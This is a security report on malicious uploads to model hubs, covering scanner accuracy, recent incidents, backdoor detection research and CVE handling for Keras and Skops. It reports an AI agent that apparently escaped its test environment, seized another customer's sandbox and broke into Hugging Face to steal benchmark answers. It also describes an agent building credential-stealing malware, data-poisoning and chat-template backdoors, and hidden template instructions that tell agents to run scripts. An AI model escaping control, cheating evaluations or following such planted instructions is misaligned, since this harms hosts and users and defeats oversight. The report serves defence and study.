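Anyone can upload a file to a model hub, and strangers will load it on their own machines. Hubs and security companies therefore search the uploads for malicious models. Some scanners only read each file, while others load the model on an isolated machine and record what it does. Malicious models are so rare that most alarms from even a fairly accurate scanner can be false. Published counts range from five to more than 50,000, largely because the searches looked for different things.

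### Forbidden lists, allowed lists and isolated running

Most scanners read a file's instructions without running them and compare the functions it would call with a list of forbidden ones. Hugging Face uses one such scanner, PickleScan, to check pickle files, which can run code when loaded. Protect AI's ModelScan covers more formats. These scanners usually take a few seconds at most, but as with Hydra's list of forbidden functions, an attacker can use something that isn't listed. An attacker may also be able to package a file so that the scanner can't read it but the loading library can. The lists also cause false alarms, because harmless models sometimes use forbidden functions.

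An allowlist, by contrast, blocks every function that isn't on it. PickleBall, a research tool, builds one by analyzing a library's source code to find which functions a type of model needs, then enforces it during loading. This can stop attacks that nobody has seen before, but it typically errs by rejecting harmless models that need a function missing from the list.

A scanner can also run the model in isolation, which doesn't require a list of functions. It loads the model on a machine that holds nothing valuable and records its system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. Rewriting the malicious code doesn't help an attacker much, because stealing a password still requires system calls to read it and send it somewhere. But loading a harmless model can also produce thousands of system calls, and in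 one earlier study 84% of the models flagged this way were false alarms. This method also misses code that stays inactive during the test, perhaps because it waits for a certain date or works only on Windows.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which tries to separate a model's own actions from background activity. It identifies the model file's format and generates a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model. It then loads and runs the model, and labels each system call with the operation that caused it. The labels carry over to any programs the model starts.

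ModelShield then compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern for password theft involves opening a credentials file, reading it, connecting to an outside address and sending data. The amount sent must roughly match the amount read, so a model that reads a system file and separately downloads its weights should not trigger an alarm.

Ali and Case compared several tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

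| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Forbidden list | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and other checks on the file | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | Allowed list | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Isolated running | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's catch rate is low partly because its misses include models that did nothing harmful. Of the 37 models it missed, 23 ran without causing harm, and 16 of those only printed text. A user may not mind if ModelShield misses such a model, but a hub that wants to remove every model with hidden code would. Another five needed packages that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught them once Ali and Case installed the packages.

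### What ModelShield found on three hubs

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Trail of Bits' Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%.

This comparison favours ModelShield, because it includes only models that ModelShield had already found. Ali and Case also ran the four other scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and checked every alarm by hand. Eight of the models were malicious, and ModelShield had found five of them. If that subset was typical of Hugging Face, about 84 of the 105,000 models there were malicious, roughly twice as many as ModelShield found.

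Most of the 41 were probably researchers' tests. The names of 31 contain "bypass" or "poc", short for proof of concept, and 35 had no recorded downloads. Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware. One was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2. Its weights should have taken up about 300 MB, but its model file was 10 kB, and loading it gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The model had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield flagged it, and Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report.

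The other real-world case was a fake adapter that collected information about the user's machine and sent it to outside addresses. Hugging Face's own scanner had flagged it, but Ali and Case list it as still online in September 2026, so a warning doesn't necessarily lead to removal. Another 28 of the models were also still online. At the time of the scan, Hugging Face had fully flagged only six of the 41 and partly flagged one.

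Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August. They examined 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two more cases of real-world malware. ModelShield detected one of these within an hour of its upload, but the model already had 126 downloads. Many of those may have come from automated programs, since few people would find an unknown model so quickly.

### Why most alarms are false

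ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,560. Suppose another scanner catches all 41 and wrongly flags just 1% of the clean models. There are 104,959 clean models, so it raises about 1,050 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are real is:

41 ÷ (41 + 1,050) ≈ 3.8%

More generally, let *p* be the proportion of models that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious models that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is then:

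*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When the share of malicious models (*p*) is tiny, reducing the false alarm rate (*f*) helps much more than raising the catch rate (*s*). In this example, raising the catch rate from 93% to 100% would find three more malicious models, while halving the false alarm rate would avoid about 525 checks of clean ones. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner would have to flag no more than about one in 2,560 clean models.

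The measured results were worse than the example. In the subset of 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565, of which only eight (1.4%) were actually malicious. They wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean models.

A test on a small collection of files can hide this problem. A quarter of the files in the comparison above were malicious, so 82% of ModelScan's alarms were correct even though it wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless files. ModelShield's perfect score on the 252 harmless files is also less conclusive than it looks, because a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would have about an 8% chance of matching it.

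The 1,050 false alarms in the example would arrive over six weeks, at about 25 a day. Staff at a large hub could check that many. Showing users every alarm unchecked would do more harm, because people who keep seeing false warnings may start to ignore them.

A hub can reduce the work by running fast scanners on every model and then testing only the flagged ones in isolation. ModelShield takes an average of 17.8 seconds per model, so it would need about 49 hours for the 10,000 models but less than three for the 565 that the other scanners flagged. But it would have confirmed only five of the eight malicious models, so a hub could not safely treat the rest as clean. This approach would also miss any malicious model that the fast scanners failed to flag.

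### Why the counts range from five to 51,700

Other searches of Hugging Face have produced very different totals. MalHug, a 2024 research tool, scanned model files and dataset-loading scripts for suspicious code. Protect AI scanned the site as part of its partnership with Hugging Face. In November 2026, the malspark project searched every public model repository for two ways of hiding an attack (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

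| Search | What it covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | More than 705,000 models | Models with malicious code | 91 |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions | Models with "unsafe or suspicious" issues | 51,700 |
| ModelShield, March to May 2026 | 105,000 Hugging Face models | Models that did something harmful when run | 41 |
| malspark, 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Models with harmful chat templates or hidden programs | 5 |

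Much of the difference comes from how a bad model is defined. "Unsafe or suspicious" is a much broader category than malicious and could include a harmless model that uses a risky function, so Protect AI's figure is closer to a count of models worth examining further. Dividing it by 4.47 million would not give a valid rate, because one model can have many versions.

Each search also covered only certain kinds of attack. Düzgün's scan looked at chat templates and at extra data in files that use GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. It was not designed to find the malicious pickle files that made up much of ModelShield's total.

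Researchers' tests inflate some counts of malicious uploads. A Hugging Face repository called *modelaudit-gguf-ssti-poc*, for example, contains a deliberately malicious file made for Huntr's model file bounty. When a bounty pays people to find ways to evade a scanner, a rise in malicious uploads may partly reflect the bounty's popularity. Tests also appeared to inflate an earlier count by the software security company JFrog, which found about 100 models that performed hidden actions (HITB, 2024, reposting an Ars Technica article). Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, but JFrog called ten "truly malicious".

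Two of the results are closer if we count only apparent attacks on real users. ModelShield's first scan found two such models among 105,000, or one in 52,500. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories in malspark's search held GGUF files, so the five malicious models malspark found come to about one in 45,000. With so few cases, the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

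Even a perfect scanner for model files would also miss other kinds of abuse on Hugging Face. In May 2026 a repository posing as an OpenAI release became one of the most popular on the site, with more than 200,000 downloads before its removal. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that a script beside the model downloaded a program that stole information from Windows machines. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts, to promote fake cheats for computer games.

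### The agent that stole its own keys

On 24 November 2026 JFrog found a fake version of a Llama language model on Hugging Face that contained code for stealing passwords and keys. The code ran if someone loaded the model with "trust_remote_code" on. It then uploaded the stolen data to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, so the traffic could look like ordinary use of the site. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's account.

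The code first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the machine that uploaded it. The stolen data showed that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built the malware and was testing it. The agent exposed its own API key, database password and list of tasks by uploading the results. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

Five hours after the first upload, the same account, under a new name, uploaded another malicious model. This one contained only code and configuration, with no weights, so a scanner that checks pickle files would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else's data had reached them.

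The quick takedown worked well, but companies can also limit the damage from undetected malicious models. ThreatRoundup recommends letting the machines that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. This would have blocked the theft even if the code had run.

### Programs hidden in GGUF files

Two days later, malspark's search found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. One account, Mir2k, had hidden a Windows program at the end of two model files, in a part that the software for running models never reads. The program could steal browser passwords, record from the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. It couldn't start by itself, so the attacker added an instruction to the chat template that made the model begin every answer with a command for the user to run. That command extracted the program and started it.

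The attacker added the two parts separately. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the attacker created the repositories on 22 November but kept the templates clean until 26 November, the day of malspark's search. Anyone who checked only the templates before then would have found nothing wrong. Hubs therefore need to rescan a model whenever its owner changes it, and users should pin the version they have checked.

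The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The user would not see it in the chat window.

Running the models in an isolated environment could easily miss both attacks, because loading them does nothing unusual and the harm begins only when a person or an agent follows the instructions. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, instead reads the template and checks for data after the end of the weights. It can also rebuild a clean file without changing the weights.

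All five models were still online, with 2,428 downloads between them, when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. The number of victims was probably much smaller, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people and some of the Mir2k downloads came before the attacker changed the templates. Faisal reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled the models.

That did not remove every copy. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found on 29 November that people could still download one of the timdedid models from Ollama, another source of models for personal computers. Its checksum matched that of the malicious file. Finders who report a malicious model can also send its checksum to other hubs, so that each hub can search for identical copies.

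### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face also processes uploaded datasets on its own machines, so a malicious upload can attack the hub itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of these machines. The intruder then took credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack but did not yet know which model the agent used.

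Eleven days later, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The intruder was an agent that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of agents' ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had broken out of OpenAI's test environment, taken over a sandbox belonging to a customer of another company, and used that sandbox as a base. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the benchmark's solutions.

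The agent got in through two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets. One let a dataset file pull in the contents of other files on the machine, which exposed secret keys and source code. The other let text in a dataset's configuration run as code. Researchers have found much the same mistake in model loaders.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agent took between 9 and 13 July, most of which achieved nothing. According to extracts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the individual weaknesses were familiar and a capable person could have exploited them, but the agent tried far more routes and quickly replaced those that failed.

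The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. It also read some operational records about searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and its published software packages were clean. The incident therefore gives no reason to think models downloaded that month had been altered, although this conclusion rests on the company's own investigation.

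Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Researchers who use AI to examine malicious uploads could run into the same problem, so it makes sense to have a local model ready.

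Anyone who scans models by running them takes a risk similar to Hugging Face's, because they are deliberately running strangers' code. Ali and Case used virtual machines that held no sensitive data. A hub that scans every upload also has to send the results back to its main systems, so it should give the scanning machines only short-lived credentials and no access to anything else.

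## Testing how a third-party model behaves

A model can load without running any code from its files and still behave in ways that harm people. A company can screen for such behavior with an acceptance test, a set of checks that a third-party model must pass before anyone relies on it. The test should cover planted backdoors, weak resistance to hostile instructions, and leakage of training data.

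A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Weak resistance to manipulation means that a user's prompt, or text in a document the model reads, can cause the model to break its rules, even if nobody has sabotaged it. Leakage occurs when a model repeats training text it has memorised, which may include private details.

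| Problem | Usual cause | How the company could test its assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Someone poisoned the training data or altered the weights | Run a trigger scanner; repeat ordinary questions with different dates, names and phrasing |
| Weak resistance | Training did not prepare the model for hostile instructions | Try many known attacks, several times each |
| Leakage | The model memorised training text | Ask it to complete partial records; search its answers for names, addresses and keys |

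A backdoor can be hard to distinguish from weak resistance to harmful requests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to compare ways of finding triggers. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained a particular word. But random words also stopped the refusals, and the median random word succeeded 53% of the time. A tester who finds a phrase that defeats a model's refusals therefore has good reason to reject the model, but not enough evidence to accuse the uploader of planting a backdoor.

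### How a backdoor gets in

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. Khilar fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question and the answer agreed with the user's suggestion. The finished models answered normally unless the phrase was present, in which case they agreed with whatever the user suggested.

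An attacker can get examples like these into a public dataset or onto web pages that developers collect for training. The developer then unknowingly trains the backdoor into the official model. The attacker can also download a finished model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples or edit its weights directly, and upload the result. A checksum would show that this copy differs from the original, but would not help if the original was already poisoned.

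*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make very large models impractical to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

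Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Gibberish is easy to notice and does limited harm. The experiment also does not show how many documents a subtler backdoor would need in a much larger model. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

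### Why ordinary tests miss it

A backdoored model can do well on standard tests because those tests are very unlikely to contain the trigger. Hughes and colleagues built backdoored models whose average accuracy on four common benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of clean versions. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, sometimes differed from the clean versions' scores by as much as 10%. Such a difference could be a useful warning, but a company usually has no clean version to compare against.

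Guessing the trigger is impractical. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or parts of words), which gives more than 100 trillion possible three-token phrases. The trigger may also be something testers would not think to change. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that made an extra tool call to send data out when the system date was in 2026. The user saw the same answer with or without the trigger. Testers should therefore record an agent's tool calls as well as its answers, and repeat some tests with different dates.

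### Searching for triggers

The most practical detection method published in 2026 is a scanner from Microsoft, which uses leakage to find backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue the text under 510 combinations of settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, with the trigger.
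2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It scores pieces of those strings. A trigger tends to make the model's answers less varied and very different from its usual ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the actual false alarm rate could be about 20%. That would be far too high for a hub scanning millions of models, but a company checking one model could reasonably investigate a false alarm.

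The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters and mostly used fixed triggers. An attacker could choose a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. They instead train a second model, presumed clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The tester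 then looks for prompts on which the two models differ most.

This method can point to a trigger's general subject. One backdoored model quoted Voldemort to users who were obsessed with Harry Potter, and milder prompts about the books also stood out. Across the eight backdoored models, the ranking of the ten highest-scoring groups of prompts was rated between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.02. But the researchers deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers, so a tester who doesn't know what to include may do worse.

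Khilar compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions, without running the suspect model. The method then ranks every token by how unusually the changed weights respond to it. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. However, an attacker who knew the method could train a model to avoid detection without weakening the backdoor.

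Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler method that tried about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the test shows only that a tester can recognise a trigger that is already among the candidates. Three automated searches that started without the trigger never found it.

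TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, was the longest research effort on this problem. It began in 2020 and covered image, language and other models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), is similarly cautious. It concludes that methods based on weights become much less effective on large models, and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that none of it remains.

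Backdoor detection may also have a theoretical limit. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that someone who trains a certain type of network can plant a backdoor that nobody can reliably detect, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. The proof does not cover language models, and it assumes that the attacker controls how the network is built. A backdoor that enters through poisoned data may be easier to find.

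### Harmless weights in an altered wrapper

A scanner that examines only the weights would also miss the rewritten wrapper in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. The wrapper code and the settings file each looked harmless, but together they changed the model's answers. The researchers tested benign changes, such as adding a banner or disclaimer. On the five models in the main test, the change appeared in 91–100% of cases, and in 68–82% after the researchers applied various scanners and filters. Scores on six of seven ordinary tasks moved by less than two percentage points.

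That attack also needed a secret key on the computer running the model, and a stranger who only uploads files would not normally control that computer. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that needs no key. They altered only the chat templates of 18 models. When the trigger appeared, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15%, and they measured no loss without it. Hugging Face's automated scans did not catch the altered files.

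The company should test the complete folder it downloaded, using the same server software and settings as the finished assistant. If it tested the weights with a clean template, it could approve a dangerous download. It should also compare both the template and the wrapper code with the original developer's versions.

### Reporting a result that varies

A model may refuse a request once and obey it the next time, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of how often a flaw occurs. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that users expect models to make some mistakes. A method that reliably gets spam past a filter is worth reporting, though one missed message hardly is. Some failures, such as an agent sending customer data to a stranger, are serious enough to report after one case.

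Suppose the company uses invented records to test whether hostile instructions in a customer's message can make the assistant reveal another customer's order. The attack succeeds in 12 of 100 trials. The report might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Checksums of the weights, tokeniser, template and any adapter |
| Software and settings | Server version, system prompt, temperature (which controls how varied the answers are), maximum answer length |
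| Prompts | All 100 attached, with an explanation of how testers chose them |
| Trials | One attempt per prompt, each in a new conversation |
| Definition of success | The answer contains an item from the other customer's order; two people checked every answer |
| Result | 12 successes in 100 trials, or 12%; 95% interval 7.0% to 19.8% |
| Comparison | Results for the same requests without the hostile instructions |
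| Records | Every answer and tool call, including failures |

The interval shows how much the result could reflect luck. *The Great Pretender* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which remains reliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. For *s* successes in *n* trials, with *p* = *s*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

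With *s* = 12 and *n* = 100, this gives 7.0% to 19.8%.

Now suppose the developer releases a fix and the company repeats the test with no successes. The fix almost certainly helped. If it had made no difference, the chance of all 12 successes falling in the first test would be about 1 in 5,800. But the flaw may still be there. To find the highest rate that would produce no successes in 100 trials at least 5% of the time, solve:

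(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3.0%

A two-sided 95% interval, calculated as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) does for unanimous results, goes up to 3.6%. A 3% success rate would still matter, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have a 78% chance of at least one success. The company would need about 300 trials without a success to lower the upper limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

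These calculations assume independent trials. Ten prompts run ten times each also make 100 trials, but runs of the same prompt tend to give similar results, so the true uncertainty would be greater. The report should state the number of prompts, the number of attempts at each, and how it counts repeated attempts. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, testers can raise almost any success rate by trying each prompt many times and counting it as a success if any attempt works.

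A company that tries only one version of an attack may badly underestimate its risk. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), all the tested versions combined succeeded on 18 to 33 percentage points more of the prompts than the best single version did.

The method of judging success can make an even larger difference. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeated harmful requests unchanged. The success rate was 100% when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, 50% when another model judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal check by people. An interval does not correct for errors in judging, so a person should check at least a sample of the answers.

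### What a pass supports

A passed test supports only the claim that this exact set of files, with these settings, showed the tested behaviour below a certain rate on these kinds of prompts. Even a success rate of 0 in 3,000 cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger was missing from all 3,000 prompts. The result may also stop applying if the company fine-tunes the model, compresses it, changes the template or upgrades the server.

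Provenance records and digital signatures help with problems that testing handles badly. A provenance record describes where a model came from, including its training data, code and earlier versions. A signature lets the company confirm who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose binding such records to a model's checksum, so that nobody can attach them to a different file. An automatic gate would then check the signatures, records and scan results before allowing the model, blocking it or holding it for human review. They have not yet published measurements of how well the gate works.

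The signature must cover the whole folder. In the wrapper experiment, the altered output still appeared in 75–82% of cases when only the model and software packages had signatures. Signing the wrapper and settings too would block the attack, if the signature came from the original developer and the company checked it.

A signature doesn't show that a model is safe. If a developer unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents, the official model would have a backdoor even though its signature was valid. With an accurate record of the training data, investigators would at least know where to look, and other users could more easily find out whether their models came from the same source.

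After testing, the company can sign the approved folder with its own key and set its servers to refuse anything else, so that no one can replace the tested model with another version. The test could still have missed a backdoor, so the company should also limit what the assistant can reach. An assistant that can read only the current customer's order and cannot contact outside addresses can leak much less if someone finds the backdoor's trigger.

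## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability

A test can show that a product does something harmful without showing that it has a vulnerability. The harm may come from a danger that the supplier has documented, a setting that the user chose, or behaviour that every model of that kind shares. Whether a finding is classed as a vulnerability affects who hears about it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that when US rules tell federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE ID for every entry. Commercial scanners also often identify a program's version and look up its CVE IDs. People who would have fixed a serious problem may therefore miss it if it has no ID.

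### Four questions, in order

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that let someone break a security policy, even one the supplier never wrote down. A finder can apply it by asking four questions.

1. Does the finding cross a security boundary, a line that the supplier promised attackers could not cross? A pickle file that runs code crosses one only if the loader's developers promised to prevent it.
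2. What access does the attacker need? The attack should give them something they didn't already have.
3. Which product broke the promise? If several products use the same component unsafely and a safe way to use it exists, the CVE rules give each of them its own ID. This fits the vulnerabilities involving Hydra, where Nvidia and Salesforce each assigned an ID for their own library.
4. Can a specific change fix it? The change might be to the code, a default setting or a model's weights. An ID doesn't depend on a fix, but it is much more useful if users can eventually do something about the problem.

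The order matters because nobody can say which product is at fault without knowing what it promised and to whom.

Under the rules, getting past a detection tool that is bound to be imperfect does not normally count as a vulnerability, so a hub's scanner would not usually get a CVE ID for missing a malicious model. If a CNA still cannot decide whether a finding is a vulnerability after a reasonable effort, it should assign an ID, which at least gives people a name for the problem.

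Many finders skip the question about access. The CVE Program (2026) surveyed people at an online forum in July about how AI had changed their work. Respondents described an increase in reports that showed no security impact or ignored whom the product was designed to trust. Several said that incorrect reports now often look professional.

### Six broken promises in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano looked for loaders that were advertised as secure but weren't. They first reviewed the documentation of five popular machine learning libraries and five model hubs. They then focused on Skops and on Keras with its "safe_mode" setting on, the two loaders that were advertised as secure and could rebuild a complete model from one file.

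The attacker in their study could create a model file and get someone to load it, but had no access to the victim's machine and could not change its settings. This made the first two questions easy to answer. If a file ran code despite the protection, an attacker who started with no access had crossed a boundary.

The researchers read the source code by hand and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which let a model file run code. The six vulnerabilities received seven CVE IDs because one of those in Keras got two.

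| Product | CVE ID | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | A file could name an ordinary Python function where Keras expected part of a model | Version 3.9 allows only trusted modules, mostly Keras's own |
| Keras | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 | A file could misuse Keras's own functions, including one that turned safe mode off | Stricter checks on what a file can use, and a list of forbidden functions |
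| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored safe mode when loading an older type of file | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to those files too |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54413 | A file could start from a permitted object and reach dangerous functions through it | Version 0.12.0 checks each step and shows it to the user |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54412 | Skops checked one name and ran a function with another | Version 0.12.0 requires the two to match |
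| Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | A feature for documenting models silently switched to a pickle-based loader | Version 0.13.0 asks for permission first |

A user's consent shifts responsibility away from the supplier only if the user can see what they are agreeing to. Skops asks users to review any unfamiliar types of object in a file and approve them before loading. In two of the attacks, the user would have seen a harmless name, such as Python's type for whole numbers, while Skops loaded something else, so approving the file would not have meant accepting the risk.

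Before this study, no flaw in Keras's safe mode or current file format had a CVE ID, although at least one had been found. In February 2024, someone reported through Huntr that Keras could open pickle data while loading weights from a rarely used type of file. Huntr appears to have rejected the report. Keras's developers fixed the problem in January 2025 without an advisory or a CVE ID, so users had little reason to notice that the update affected their security.

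### Google's change of mind about safe mode

Keras supports Lambda layers, which let a developer put almost any Python code inside a model. The documentation described safe mode as a way to block unsafe Lambda layers, with a warning that loading a model with it off could run arbitrary code. Digregorio and colleagues' first attack did not use a Lambda layer, so on a narrow reading it was outside what safe mode was meant to block. But most readers would take the warning to mean that loading a model with safe mode on would not run arbitrary code. Google, the CNA that handled the Keras reports, accepted the finding as a vulnerability and assigned CVE-2025-1550.

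The fix limited model files to functions from trusted modules, most of them part of Keras. The researchers then found that some of those functions were dangerous. A Lambda layer could call an internal Keras function to turn off safe mode, then call another to load a second model with no protection. Google assigned CVE-2025-9906 to this. CVE-2025-8747 covers a related way of downloading files, which a researcher at JFrog had reported independently at about the same time. The CVE rules would also have let Google treat both as the result of an incomplete fix and reuse the original ID. New IDs were more helpful because users who had upgraded to version 3.9 could see that they needed to upgrade again.

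The third report was the simplest. Keras can still open models in HDF5, an older format that can store Lambda layers. When a user loaded an HDF5 model with safe mode on, Keras didn't pass the setting to the code that read HDF5 files, so any code in the file could run without warning.

Google's security team marked this report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary because it was not reliable enough, and that its panel had changed its view while dealing with the previous report. It added that it did not speak for the Keras team, which might disagree. The researchers contacted the Keras developers privately through GitHub. The developers accepted the report and fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3, and Google assigned CVE-2025-9905.

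Google's panel had a reasonable argument. Its team told the researchers that "models are code" and that a truly safe mode was not really possible in Python. The attack on the first fix supports this. A supplier that promises a security boundary it cannot defend encourages people to load files from strangers and will probably have to keep issuing patches.

But "infeasible" was a poor description of this flaw. Although the developers could not guarantee that safe mode would stop every attack, they could and did make it apply to older files. The setting was also still called "safe_mode", and people who relied on it would not have known about the decision, because Google's panel had explained it only in private messages.

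Digregorio and colleagues' survey suggests how much the name "safe mode" may have mattered. Besides the PyTorch code, the 53 respondents, who had not been told that the survey was about security, saw two nearly identical pieces of Keras code, one with safe mode off and one with it on. With it on, their average comfort with loading the model rose from 4.5 out of 10 to 7.8, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8, four of whom were security specialists. PyTorch's "weights_only" setting, which has a plainer name, produced a smaller change, but the two settings also work differently, so the name may explain only part of the gap.

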